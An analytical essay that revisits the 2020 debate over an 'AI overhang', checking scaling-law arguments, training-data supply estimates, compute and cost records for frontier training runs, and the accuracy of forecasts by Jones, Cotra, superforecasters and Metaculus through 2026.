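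OpenAI's data make it even harder to separate the two. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, each equal drop in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, so the decline should have slowed if compute grew steadily.

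Better methods are an obvious explanation, but there are others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the new rate looks fast partly because the old one was slow. He also reports that Toby Ord, who wrote *The Scaling Paradox*, suspects the bend may come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small. METR's estimate is also uncertain, with a range of four to ten times according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which adds that the models' measured capabilities did not speed up to match.

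OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had fixed whatever was holding pretraining back, applied the methods it had accumulated in the meantime, and then used a "compute overhang" to train several larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that it is the explanation that alternatives have to improve on.

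If gw is right, OpenAI owned the chips for larger runs long before it could use them effectively, and better methods let it use the surplus. The jump in 2026 would then have come from both algorithms and compute, and it would be pointless to ask which one caused it. OpenAI could have tried the larger runs earlier, but without those methods it would probably have wasted much of the compute.

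## Whether there was enough text to train much larger models

To get the most from GPT-3's compute, OpenAI would have needed about a trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Larger runs need even more, and people write new text far more slowly than companies can buy chips. Jones concluded in 2020 that text was unlikely to run short. But Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that following their scaling advice would eventually leave a large model with too little text.

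### A warning in the 2020 scaling laws

A model trained on too little text overfits, which means that it learns peculiarities of that text that don't help it predict anything else. Kaplan and colleagues measured how much text a model of a given size needs to avoid this. For a fully trained model, they found that overfitting stays within about 0.02 nats if

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74.

A model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters therefore needs about a trillion tokens, more than three times what OpenAI used. The 2020 advice for a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute was to train a model with about 5 trillion parameters on about a trillion tokens, but by this rule such a model needs 12 trillion. The gap widens as compute grows, because the text needed grows as C^0.54, where C is compute, while the text used in compute-efficient training grows only as C^0.26.

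Some shortfall is harmless, since compute-efficient training stops well before the model has learned all it can. The trouble comes when the promised loss is lower than the text allows. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the lowest loss that any model can reach with D tokens is

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095,

which gives 1.46 nats for a trillion tokens. Their formula for compute gives 1.40 nats for the hundredfold run that uses those same trillion tokens. Both can't be right. Even an ideal model would need more than 1.5 trillion tokens to reach 1.40.

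Kaplan and colleagues expected the conflict that had puzzled Jones to arise at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, so GPT-3 might already have passed it. One reader of Jones's post concluded that GPT-3 was close to the limit of the scaling law, and that somebody could certainly train a much larger GPT, but data rather than compute would limit it.

In a comment, Gwern called the crossing point vague and thought it had probably moved further out. That was a fair criticism of the number, but two power laws with different exponents still have to cross somewhere.

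### A better extractor or a bigger quarry

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020), OpenAI's researchers reported the same conflict in models trained on small images and proposed an explanation. A larger model learns more from each example the first time it sees it, which is why putting compute into larger models had worked so well. Eventually, they suggested, a model will learn nearly everything it can from an example the first time, and making it larger will add little. The loss can then fall only as fast as new data allows, and the best split of compute may shift towards data. They called this hypothesis plausible but had not tested it.

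In *the scaling inconsistency*, the blogger nostalgebraist compared a model to a machine that extracts something from a quarry. A better machine gets more out of the same rock, but once it has extracted everything, the owner needs a bigger quarry. From OpenAI's chart, nostalgebraist judged that the full GPT-3 was already close to extracting all it could from its training data, while its smaller versions were not. Nostalgebraist thought this suggested that training on text alone would stop being productive not far beyond GPT-3, though it didn't refute the scaling hypothesis.

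The pessimism rested on an estimate of how much text was available. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about 238 billion distinct tokens, using some of them more than once. The largest source, a public archive of web pages called Common Crawl, came to 410 billion tokens, which nostalgebraist thought was practically all the text that existed. Nobody had shown that a collection ten or a hundred times larger could be as good and as varied, so a smarter GPT-4 would probably have to learn from images and other material too.

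Gwern replied that specialised collections were more varied than they looked. Programmers share code on the website GitHub, but people have also used it to post banned books and organise protests, and a model could pick up general skills from all of this. Gwern also suggested having a small model discard any text it could predict easily. As nostalgebraist pointed out, that helps only someone who has more text than they have the compute to train on.

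Common Crawl held far more text than the 410 billion tokens OpenAI kept after filtering it. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the whole archive at about 96 trillion words, more than 200 times as much. Much of that was rubbish, so the amount of usable text depended heavily on how good the filtering was.

### The conflict disappears and the demand grows

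The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 predicts loss from model size and amount of text together. The lowest loss for a given compute budget is one point on that formula, so it can never be lower than the formula allows for the same amount of text. The contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues warned about in 2020 therefore cannot arise. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing text as the square root of compute, which is very close to the C^0.54 that Kaplan and colleagues had calculated for avoiding overfitting as part of their warning.

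*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the 2020 error to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embedding parameters out of their parameter counts. These parameters form the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. The table can be a third of the total in a model with around 100 million parameters, but it is less than 1% of GPT-3, so leaving it out distorts comparisons between small and large models. Simulating the 2022 study with the same omission, and at the small scale used in 2020, gives an exponent close to the 2020 one.

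The later formula also implies that models could still learn much more from text beyond the old crossing point. With the constants refitted in 2024, GPT-3's loss was still 0.19 nats above the lowest possible, and a run with 100 times the compute, divided well between model size and data, would remove about 60% of that gap. The last reductions in loss may matter more than their size suggests. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, image models that were further trained to classify pictures kept improving with size, even when their original loss had almost stopped falling.

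So a much larger run would have been worthwhile, provided the developer had the text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best number of tokens for a given compute is √(20C/6), and for a thousand times GPT-3's compute that is

√(20/6 × 3.14 × 10^26) ≈ 3.2 × 10^13,

or 32 trillion tokens, for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

| Compute | Tokens, 2020 advice | Tokens, 2022 rule | Parameters, 2022 rule |
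|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's | 0.3 trillion | 1 trillion | 51 billion |
| 100 times GPT-3's | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 510 billion |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's | about 2 trillion | 32 trillion | 1.6 trillion |

Jones estimated that a run with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would need 10 trillion tokens. He assumed that text should grow as the square root of compute, which was the more demanding of the two rates in the 2020 paper and turned out to be right. But he started from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, which was less than a third of what a model trained with that much compute should have had. His estimate is about right for a run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute.

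The 130 million books he relied on come to roughly 14 trillion tokens, if they average just under 80,000 words each. That would have been enough for the hundredfold run but less than half of what the thousandfold run needed. Not even Google had scanned all the books, and to train on those still in copyright, a company would have had to get permission or be willing to proceed without it.

### Nostalgebraist's second look

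In July 2022 nostalgebraist returned to the subject in a widely read essay, *chinchilla's wild implications*. It applied DeepMind's formula to the large models of the day and found that training them on more text would have helped a great deal, while adding parameters would barely have helped. In the essay, nostalgebraist also complained that published papers described their text sources too vaguely for anyone to tell how much good text was left.

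The argument used the 2022 constants, as Besiroglu and colleagues noted when they refitted them. The table shows how much of each model's loss, in nats, comes from its limited size and how much from its limited training text, under both the 2022 and the refitted constants.

| | Size, 2022 constants | Text, 2022 constants | Size, 2024 constants | Text, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
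| Gopher | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| PaLM | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The refit roughly halves the penalty for having too little text. For the three models trained in the old way, that penalty is still at least twice the penalty for having too few parameters, so nostalgebraist was right about them. For Chinchilla, the two penalties are now about equal, as one would expect of a model trained with the best split between parameters and text.

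One forum user discussing the essay thought "bottleneck" was the wrong word for the situation. The user argued that DeepMind had shown everyone how to get much better results for the same money, and that the industry was good at solving problems like finding more text. A company could transcribe all of YouTube, throw out text that interfered with training, or spend a few billion dollars on the problem. The user also said that some reasons for this confidence were better not discussed publicly, which makes it hard to know how much weight to give the user's view.

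### When would the text run out?

In October 2022, Villalobos and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, made the first detailed forecast of when developers would run out of training text. The largest training set then had about 2 trillion words, and such sets were doubling in size roughly every 16 months. The researchers compared this growth with the supply of text and estimated that all the text people had put online would last until sometime between 2030 and 2050. They thought developers would almost certainly use up the "high-quality" text they preferred, such as books, scientific papers, news, code and selected web pages, before 2027. They estimated this stock at 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion, growing by only 4% or 5% a year.

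For the overhang, the useful question is how large a training run that stock could have supported. At about 0.75 words per token, 9 trillion words is 12 trillion tokens. The compute-optimal run for that much text takes

6/20 × (1.2 × 10^13)² ≈ 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is about 140 times GPT-3's compute. The ends of the range give roughly 40 and 500 times. An earlier estimate that Villalobos and colleagues cite was far gloomier. It left room for a model only 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla, which works out at less than five times GPT-3's compute. If either was right, good text would have run out well before Jones's thousandfold run, and on the gloomier estimate before his hundredfold one.

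Both estimates were much too low. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised their forecast and put the usable stock of public text at 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate rose about fivefold because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful, could be better training material than a hand-picked collection. It rose by another factor of two to five because researchers had also found that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm.

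The compute that a stock of text can support grows as the square of the amount of text. The new estimate of the stock is therefore enough for a training run with about 86,000 times the compute of GPT-3's, and the low end of the range is enough for one with over 9,000 times as much. Villalobos and colleagues now expected developers to use up the public text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. That forecast assumes the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens. If developers used a hundred times as many tokens per parameter, the text would have run out by 2025.

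In their first forecast, Villalobos and colleagues predicted demand well but underestimated supply. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which was more than their central 2022 estimate of the whole high-quality stock. Training sets reached that size about when they had predicted. The supply was larger than they thought because developers learned to find good text in previously ignored sources, a possibility the 2022 paper had listed among its limitations.

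### After the easy text

Some developers did seem to run into trouble. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* relays a late-2024 report in The Information about Orion, a model OpenAI was preparing. Employees who had used Orion said that it improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better than GPT-4 at coding. OpenAI staff and other researchers blamed a shortage of high-quality text. These accounts are second-hand, and OpenAI's difficulties with large runs in those years may have had other causes. Its pretraining loss began falling much faster in 2026, so if text was the problem, the company found a way around it.

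Training sets kept growing, and in 2025 Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3. By the 2022 rule, that would have been enough for Jones's thousandfold run, although Alibaba used it to train much smaller models. A rough check for 2026 can use Kaplan's disclosure that most new Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Compute-optimal training on that budget would use at most 18 trillion tokens. Training at a hundred times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, the top of the range that Patel and Han describe, would use about 180 trillion, still below the central estimate of 300 trillion.

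Developers can also create text, but paying people to write it doesn't work at this scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But training a model mainly on other models' output can make its own output more uniform and less realistic. Model-generated text works better for training in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check each answer and keep only the good ones.

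Reinforcement learning goes furthest in turning compute into data, because the model's own scored attempts become the training material and the developer needs no more human writing. The supply of tasks with checkable answers then becomes a limit. The returns also seem to be poor. Ten times as much reinforcement learning appears to give about the same gain as letting a finished model use three times as much compute on each answer, and matching a hundredfold increase in compute per answer takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

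A shortage of text would therefore have caused some delay to the run Jones had in mind, but little else. If training sets had kept growing at their 2022 pace, the largest would have reached 10 trillion tokens in the spring of 2025, and Meta passed that mark a year earlier. A company in a hurry could probably have reached it even sooner, since developers were spending far less on text than on chips. The shortage had a larger effect on the kind of model developers trained. When Meta trained a model with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, it used 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, instead of the 5 trillion parameters and one trillion tokens that the 2020 advice called for.

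## Whether the predicted jump in spending came

Meta's Llama 3, released in July 2024, was the first model whose developer disclosed using more than a hundred times GPT-3's compute, though it was probably not the first to use that much. The table below lists GPT-3, the later models that set records, and Llama 3. The compute figures for GPT-4, Gemini and Grok 3 are outside estimates. Several of the costs come from the 2025 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field.

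| Model | Date | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1 | $4.6 million (Li) |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 | about $11 million (at $2 per A100-hour) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | about 64 | $50 million (Epoch AI), $79 million (AI Index) |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | about 5 × 10^25 | about 160 | $192 million (AI Index) |
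| Llama 3, largest version | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 121 | $170 million (AI Index) |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 4 × 10^26 | about 1,300 | about $700 million (at $2.50 per H100-hour) |

The best single guess for the first hundredfold run is Gemini, in late 2023, about 41 months after Jones's post. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size, and reports range from 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters (Meyer, 2024). If the estimate of GPT-4's compute is too low by a factor of 1.6, then GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training by August 2022, was already a hundredfold run. If the Gemini estimate is too high by the same factor, the first hundredfold run was Meta's.

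xAI's Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP. The figure of 4 × 10^26 is what Berg and Ho's comparison with the largest known run of mid-2025 implies. If so, Grok 3 also passed the thousandfold mark that Jones had thought existing budgets could reach. Its cost follows from the useful speed of an H100 in Meta's Llama 3 run, 400 trillion operations a second:

4 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 280 million chip-hours,

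or $700 million at $2.50 an hour. Such prices are very uncertain. The same method gives only $66 million for Llama 3, while the AI Index figure implies a rent of more than $6 an hour.

Nobody made a hundredfold jump over the previous compute record. In this table, the record rose by factors of 8, 8, 2.5 and 8. Between GPT-3 and Grok 3, compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, and the cost of the largest run grew a little under threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that costs grew about 3.1-fold a year between 2009 and July 2022, and Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* found growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016. So spending on the largest runs kept growing at about the same rate as before GPT-3.

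The cost of a training run also took longer than its compute to reach a hundred times GPT-3's level, because chips improved in the meantime. In 2023, a run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute was possible for perhaps $100 million to $200 million. Grok 3 was probably the first run to cost a hundred times as much as GPT-3.

### Jones's second thoughts

In April 2021 a reader of *Are we in an AI overhang?* asked whether Jones had changed his mind. Jones replied that he now considered the post "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He said reality had "substantially undershot" his fears, and he was not unhappy about that.

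Jones made the old prediction more concrete by taking 18 months as the upper limit of a timeline "measured in months", which sets a deadline of January 2022. The largest run announced by then used about four times GPT-3's compute. Google probably had PaLM by then but had not announced it, and even PaLM used only eight times GPT-3's compute. Jones had overestimated the growth by a factor of at least twelve.

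His fallback prediction, a substantial chance of a run ten times larger within 18 months, was much more accurate. PaLM counts as either a near miss or a late one, depending on whether the 18 months began with his original post or with the reply.

Jones was right to keep believing that much larger budgets were possible. Sixteen months after his reply, OpenAI had finished training GPT-4. The run used about 64 times GPT-3's compute and cost well under the $1 billion he had once thought a company might have to spend. Based on the AI Index's cost figure for GPT-4, a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have cost about $120 million.

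Others in the discussion expected the growth to show up in parameter counts. One reader said people who trained large models were very confident of seeing 100 trillion parameters before the end of the decade. Another extrapolated the trend and predicted that number within two to four years. Both forecasts predated the 2022 compute-optimal result. In 2026 a commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Anthropic's Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters.

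### A billion dollars by 2025

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a more careful forecast in 2020. Her "biological anchors" report estimated how much compute it might take to train transformative AI, mostly by comparison with the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. For the second estimate, she predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, with $300 million as a conservative alternative. In 2022 she lowered her probability of a $1 billion run by that date.

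On the rental estimate, Grok 3 cost about 70% of Cotra's central figure and more than twice her conservative one. If owning the chips cost xAI about half the rental price, as Cottier and colleagues found for other models, the run cost about $350 million and her conservative figure was closer. Cotra also expected spending to rise sooner than it did. She forecast a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, when the largest known runs cost a fraction of that. Her forecasts included secret runs, which she guessed would be two to eight times larger than published ones.

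Her forecast looks even better in terms of compute. In 2020 she expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so her billion dollars would have bought

10^9 × 4 × 10^17 = 4 × 10^26 FLOP,

the same as the estimate for Grok 3. An exact match is partly luck, but she had based the price on rented chips, and an H100 at $2.50 an hour gives about 5.8 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which is not far off.

### The superforecasters

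The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a much larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the most aggressive version of their forecast was only $70 million.

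The median forecast was out of date before the tournament ended. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in August 2022, at a cost of $50 million or $79 million, and participants could change their forecasts until 31 October. They could not have known about the model, because OpenAI kept it secret until March 2023. But the question covered unreleased models, and Hadshar found no sign in the participants' written arguments that they had considered that there might be a large secret run. Many had multiplied the current cost by a modest factor.

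Their forecast for later years was less accurate. They expected the cost to double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. At that rate, with a starting cost of $35 million, the first $1 billion run would come in about 2065.

In a discussion of these forecasts, one reader was baffled by how low they were. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it in the form of computing. The reader estimated that even the most aggressive superforecasters expected the largest run of 2032 to cost only about a quarter as much as that computing. Another reader replied that the forecasts were low but not ridiculous, since people had made them before ChatGPT, Microsoft's much larger investment and solid information about GPT-4. The early date excuses some of the error in the 2024 figure, but less of the error in the 8.4-year doubling time, which required growth in spending to slow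 drastically from a rate that forecasters could have looked up.

The tournament's experts, most of whom did not specialise in AI, did better. Their forecasts for the inputs to Cotra's model tended to be about an order of magnitude closer to hers.

### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus asked its users to predict both compute and cost. Its question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) opened in January 2021 and covered several dates. For one date, the median forecast was about 17,000 petaflop/s-days, and the middle half of the forecasts fell between 7,700 and 37,300.

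Metaculus has published two different results for that forecast: 13,500 petaflop/s-days, or 3.7 times GPT-3's compute, and 321,000, or 88 times. The forecasters had settled on 17,000, which was slightly too high if the first result is right and too low by a factor of 19 if the second is. The lower result fits the beginning of 2022, before Google announced PaLM, and the higher one only makes sense after GPT-4. The same question for another date resolved at 31,700 petaflop/s-days, a little above PaLM, which places that date between April 2022 and March 2023. Forecasters who knew about GPT-4 would hardly have settled on 17,000, so the forecast was almost certainly for the early date and 13,500 is the right result. In that case, the forecasters judged the speed of scaling very well at a time when Jones was expecting a hundredfold jump.

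Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) opened in June 2023, so the one year it has resolved is 2023 or later. The median forecast for that year was $128 million. Metaculus put the outcome at $178 million, which was within the middle half of forecasts.

Some forecasts from people running AI companies were no better. Cottier and colleagues reported in 2024 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and perhaps $10 billion by 2026. The most expensive model of 2024 in the AI Index figures cost $170 million. Judging by Grok 3, the $1 billion forecast looks only slightly early, but no published estimate of a run's cost is anywhere near $10 billion.

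| Date | Claim | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Jones: 100 times GPT-3 within months | Compute of the largest run | 4 to 8 times after 18 months; 100 times probably in late 2023 |
| 2020 | Cotra: $1 billion by 2025, conservatively $300 million; less confident of $1 billion in 2022 | Cost of the largest run | Roughly $350–700 million (Grok 3) |
| From January 2021 | Metaculus: 17,000 petaflop/s-days, probably by early 2022 | Compute of the largest run | Probably 13,500 |
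| April 2021 | Jones: a substantial chance of 10 times GPT-3 within 18 months | Compute of the largest announced run | 8 times in April 2022 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters: $35 million by the end of 2024 | Cost of the largest run | $50–79 million in 2022; up to $192 million by the end of 2023 |
| From June 2023 | Metaculus: $128 million, in a year no earlier than 2023 | Cost of the largest run | $178 million |
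| 2024 | Amodei: about $1 billion in 2024, up to $10 billion within two more years | Cost of one run | About $170 million in 2024; perhaps $700 million in early 2025 |

### One run and a year's computing bill

When AI companies are said to spend billions of dollars on training a model, the figure is usually a company's computing bill for a whole year, which also covers answering customers' questions, experiments and all its other training runs. These annual bills have grown much faster than the cost of any single run.

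OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that quarterly rate, Anthropic would spend about 90 times as much in a year as it did in 2023.

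Anthropic's training runs were small by comparison. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models of 2026 stayed below 10^26 FLOP. At the speed and price used for Grok 3, a run of exactly that size costs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) × $2.50 ≈ $174 million.

Anthropic spent enough on computing in one quarter to pay for more than fifty such runs. Even if the real price was three times higher, the final training run for a typical Claude model cost little compared with the rest of the company's computing.

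Spending did rise by something like the hundredfold that Jones had in mind, but the increase came several years later and in companies' total computing bills. He was thinking of a research project in which managers would set aside a large sum to train one model. By 2026 most of the money went into a business that sold the output of many models and continuously trained new ones.

### Why the money came when it did

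Jones had expected GPT-3 itself to convince executives, but a product convinced most of them. According to Epoch AI, the boom began when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and language models quickly gained hundreds of millions of users. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. Companies that had moved slowly in the two years after GPT-3 no longer had to imagine the customers and revenue, because they could now see them.

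OpenAI finished GPT-4 before it had this evidence, about three months before ChatGPT came out, when its income from language models was still small. That is the best support for Gwern's view that conviction was what was missing, since a company with more conviction and less money than Google took the largest step. But it also partly supports the sceptics, because OpenAI took that step two years after GPT-3, with newer chips, and spent tens of millions of dollars instead of a billion.

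For the rest of the industry, revenue explains the rise in spending better than belief in scaling laws does. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which allowed it to rent far more computing. Investors have also funded more spending than revenue alone would allow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest developers plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. It still concludes from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

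Spending was also only part of the reason that AI models improved. Scott Alexander made this point about Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), drawing on a report card by John Crox. Crox compared the assumptions of Cotra's model, and of a later version by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The assumptions about spending growth and the falling price of computing were close to the data. Crox found the large error in the assumption that algorithmic progress would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%, which means efficiency roughly tripled each year.

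In the data that Crox used, compute grew 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 3.0-fold, so what a training run could achieve grew as if compute had risen 10.7-fold a year. The older models expected 3.6-fold for both effects together. Dividing that by their 1.3-fold for algorithms leaves an expected growth in compute of about 2.8-fold. Over five years the errors compound very differently:

compute: (3.6 ÷ 2.8)^5 ≈ 3.5 times too low,

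algorithms: (3.0 ÷ 1.3)^5 ≈ 65 times too low.

Part of the smaller error arose because developers began training for longer, which the models did not account for. The larger error came from weak evidence, since Cotra relied mainly on OpenAI's study of image classifiers and then assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than the study had found. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Astral Codex Ten notes later research that found faster progress on harder tasks, where more room for improvement remains. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

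Alexander credits the forecasters with more or less predicting the giant data-centre buildout. That is generous to Cotra, whose billion dollars was for a single training run and who was not forecasting the whole industry's spending on buildings and chips. But the review's main point still holds. Better methods multiplied the value of a training run by about three each year, roughly as much as the growth in spending did. In 2020 both sides of the overhang debate mostly argued about whether companies would spend more, and few of them expected better methods to contribute as much as spending.

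### The state of spending in 2026

Companies were spending far more on AI by 2026 than in 2020. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) expected the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, to make nearly $700 billion in AI capital spending that year. Some of that was for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before, and projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. Epoch AI also expected a broader measure, spending on AI chips and data centres, to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of the world's output.

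Much of this equipment never trains or runs a leading language model. By the end of 2025, companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, though some were not yet installed. Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the operating capacity. Google rents many of its chips to cloud customers, and Meta uses a large share of its own to choose which posts and advertisements to show users.

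The size of the largest runs is less clear. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. In response, a forum user who makes detailed compute estimates commented under backslashN's post, halving an earlier guess for the Claude Opus 4 series from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. The estimate for Grok 3 also comes from outsiders, so the thousandfold mark is less certain than the hundredfold one, for which Meta published its own figure.

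In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that ten models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* about reaching 10^27 FLOP by June 2027. The user who revised the Opus estimate guessed that a training run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 4,800 times GPT-3's compute. That is a quarter of the user's earlier guess.

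These numbers allow a rough calculation of the spending overhang that remained. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 100,000 two years earlier. If it had used all of them on one run for 90 days, at the speed Meta reached with Llama 3, the total would have been

1.7 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 5.3 × 10^27 FLOP,

about 13 times the estimate for Grok 3. That is close to the value of 10 that chips and engineering allowed in 2020 and 2021, despite the enormous growth in spending since. It is also an upper limit, because OpenAI would have had to stop serving customers and running experiments for three months, and to link chips in many different places.

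The leading developers could still enlarge their runs by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's example, if two developers together start with 20% of the total and both growth rates continue, they have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's total. To keep up fourfold growth, companies would then have to more than double their capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

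## Whether an overhang is a reason to hurry, to race or to wait

At the end of 2025 OpenAI had enough chips for a training run about 13 times larger than the record, if it had stopped everything else for three months. People who broadly agreed about GPT-3 drew conflicting conclusions about how to respond to such a gap. Jones thought safety research had become urgent. One reader of his post worried that a comment there about OpenAI's bet on scaling would persuade other companies to compete with OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later argued that developing AI early would keep the gap small. But a large gap could also be a reason to hold back, because one visible success might lead many developers to close it at once.

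### Less time for safety research

After GPT-3, Jones stopped what he was doing and moved into AI safety. If a model a hundred times larger could appear within months, research that takes years had to start before then, and it had to address the kind of AI companies were about to build. In the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, he complained that much safety work seemed to be about "a hypothetical kind of AI" instead.

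Other readers gave reasons not to follow him. A researcher might think neural networks so hard to make safe that it was better to prepare for a future in which AGI takes a long time to arrive. Retraining might make the researcher much less productive for a long time, and there were few ready-made projects to join. Another reader imagined a small organisation that had tried in 2010 to make that year's AI designs safe. Much of its work would have been of no use, though early results might have attracted money and talent that it could later have moved to neural networks.

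Jones's timing was wrong, since the hundredfold run probably came only in late 2023, but this barely weakens his advice. Researchers who started in 2020 had more time than they expected. Someone who changes career because of a jump that never comes has lost far less than a company that spends a billion dollars for the same reason. The advice holds for anyone who expects powerful AI soon, with or without a jump. An overhang adds the risk that researchers will have no intermediate models to learn from, but several appeared after GPT-3.

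A more serious objection is that early safety researchers have little to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made this point about the 2023 calls to pause AI. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive much, and he compared research on their risks to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". GPT-3 was even weaker. But Jones feared that the first models worth studying might arrive too late for anyone to study them, and an existing field would at least be ready.

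### Scaling before a rival does

An overhang makes any lead fragile, because a rival with enough money and access to chips could start catching up as soon as it decided to. A company that expects the first mover to win may therefore not want to wait. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment" and invest aggressively, as the United States did in science and space after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Gwern doubted it at the time. The essay also asks whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which people talked casually about models 100 times larger, trained on video and robotics as well as text. An editor's note on that question, dated October 2025, reads "Roughly, yes."

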